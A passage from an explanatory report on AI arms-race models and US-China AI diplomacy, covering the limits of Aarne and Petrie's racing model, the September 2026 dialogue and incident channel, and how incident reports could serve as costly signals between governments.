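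Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model is simplistic. In it, defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe that destroys both sides, which makes racing look less attractive than it probably is. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of zero, the agreement in the example is stable only if s is below about 68 per cent. The model also has nothing between full compliance and cheating, whereas real countries would argue about a refused inspection or a suspicious building. Finally, a high enough danger in the model would deter even a state that was certain to win. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, because a state with a secure lead could slow down and make its technology safer.

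### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Any arrangement of this kind would require the two governments to negotiate in detail about AI. The incident channel and further talks they agreed on in September 2026 followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The United States announced them on 25 September, calling the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026).

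So there is a channel for reporting incidents, but it doesn't give either side the right to count chips or enter data centres. Patell and Guest would classify most private assurances given in such talks as cheap talk. They still think officials who meet regularly can find out whether the other side believes their commitments, renew those commitments as leaders change, and negotiate the more expensive measures that would make them credible. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller likewise recommends talks between the two countries about reducing AI risks and sharing benefits, though he expects them to help only a little at first.

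The incident channel could carry modest costly signals before any treaty exists. A government that reported an accident its rival could not have discovered would suffer some embarrassment and might reveal something about its systems. A government intent on hiding its programme would be less willing to make such a report. Silence would be much harder to interpret, because a year without accidents looks the same from abroad as a year of unreported accidents.
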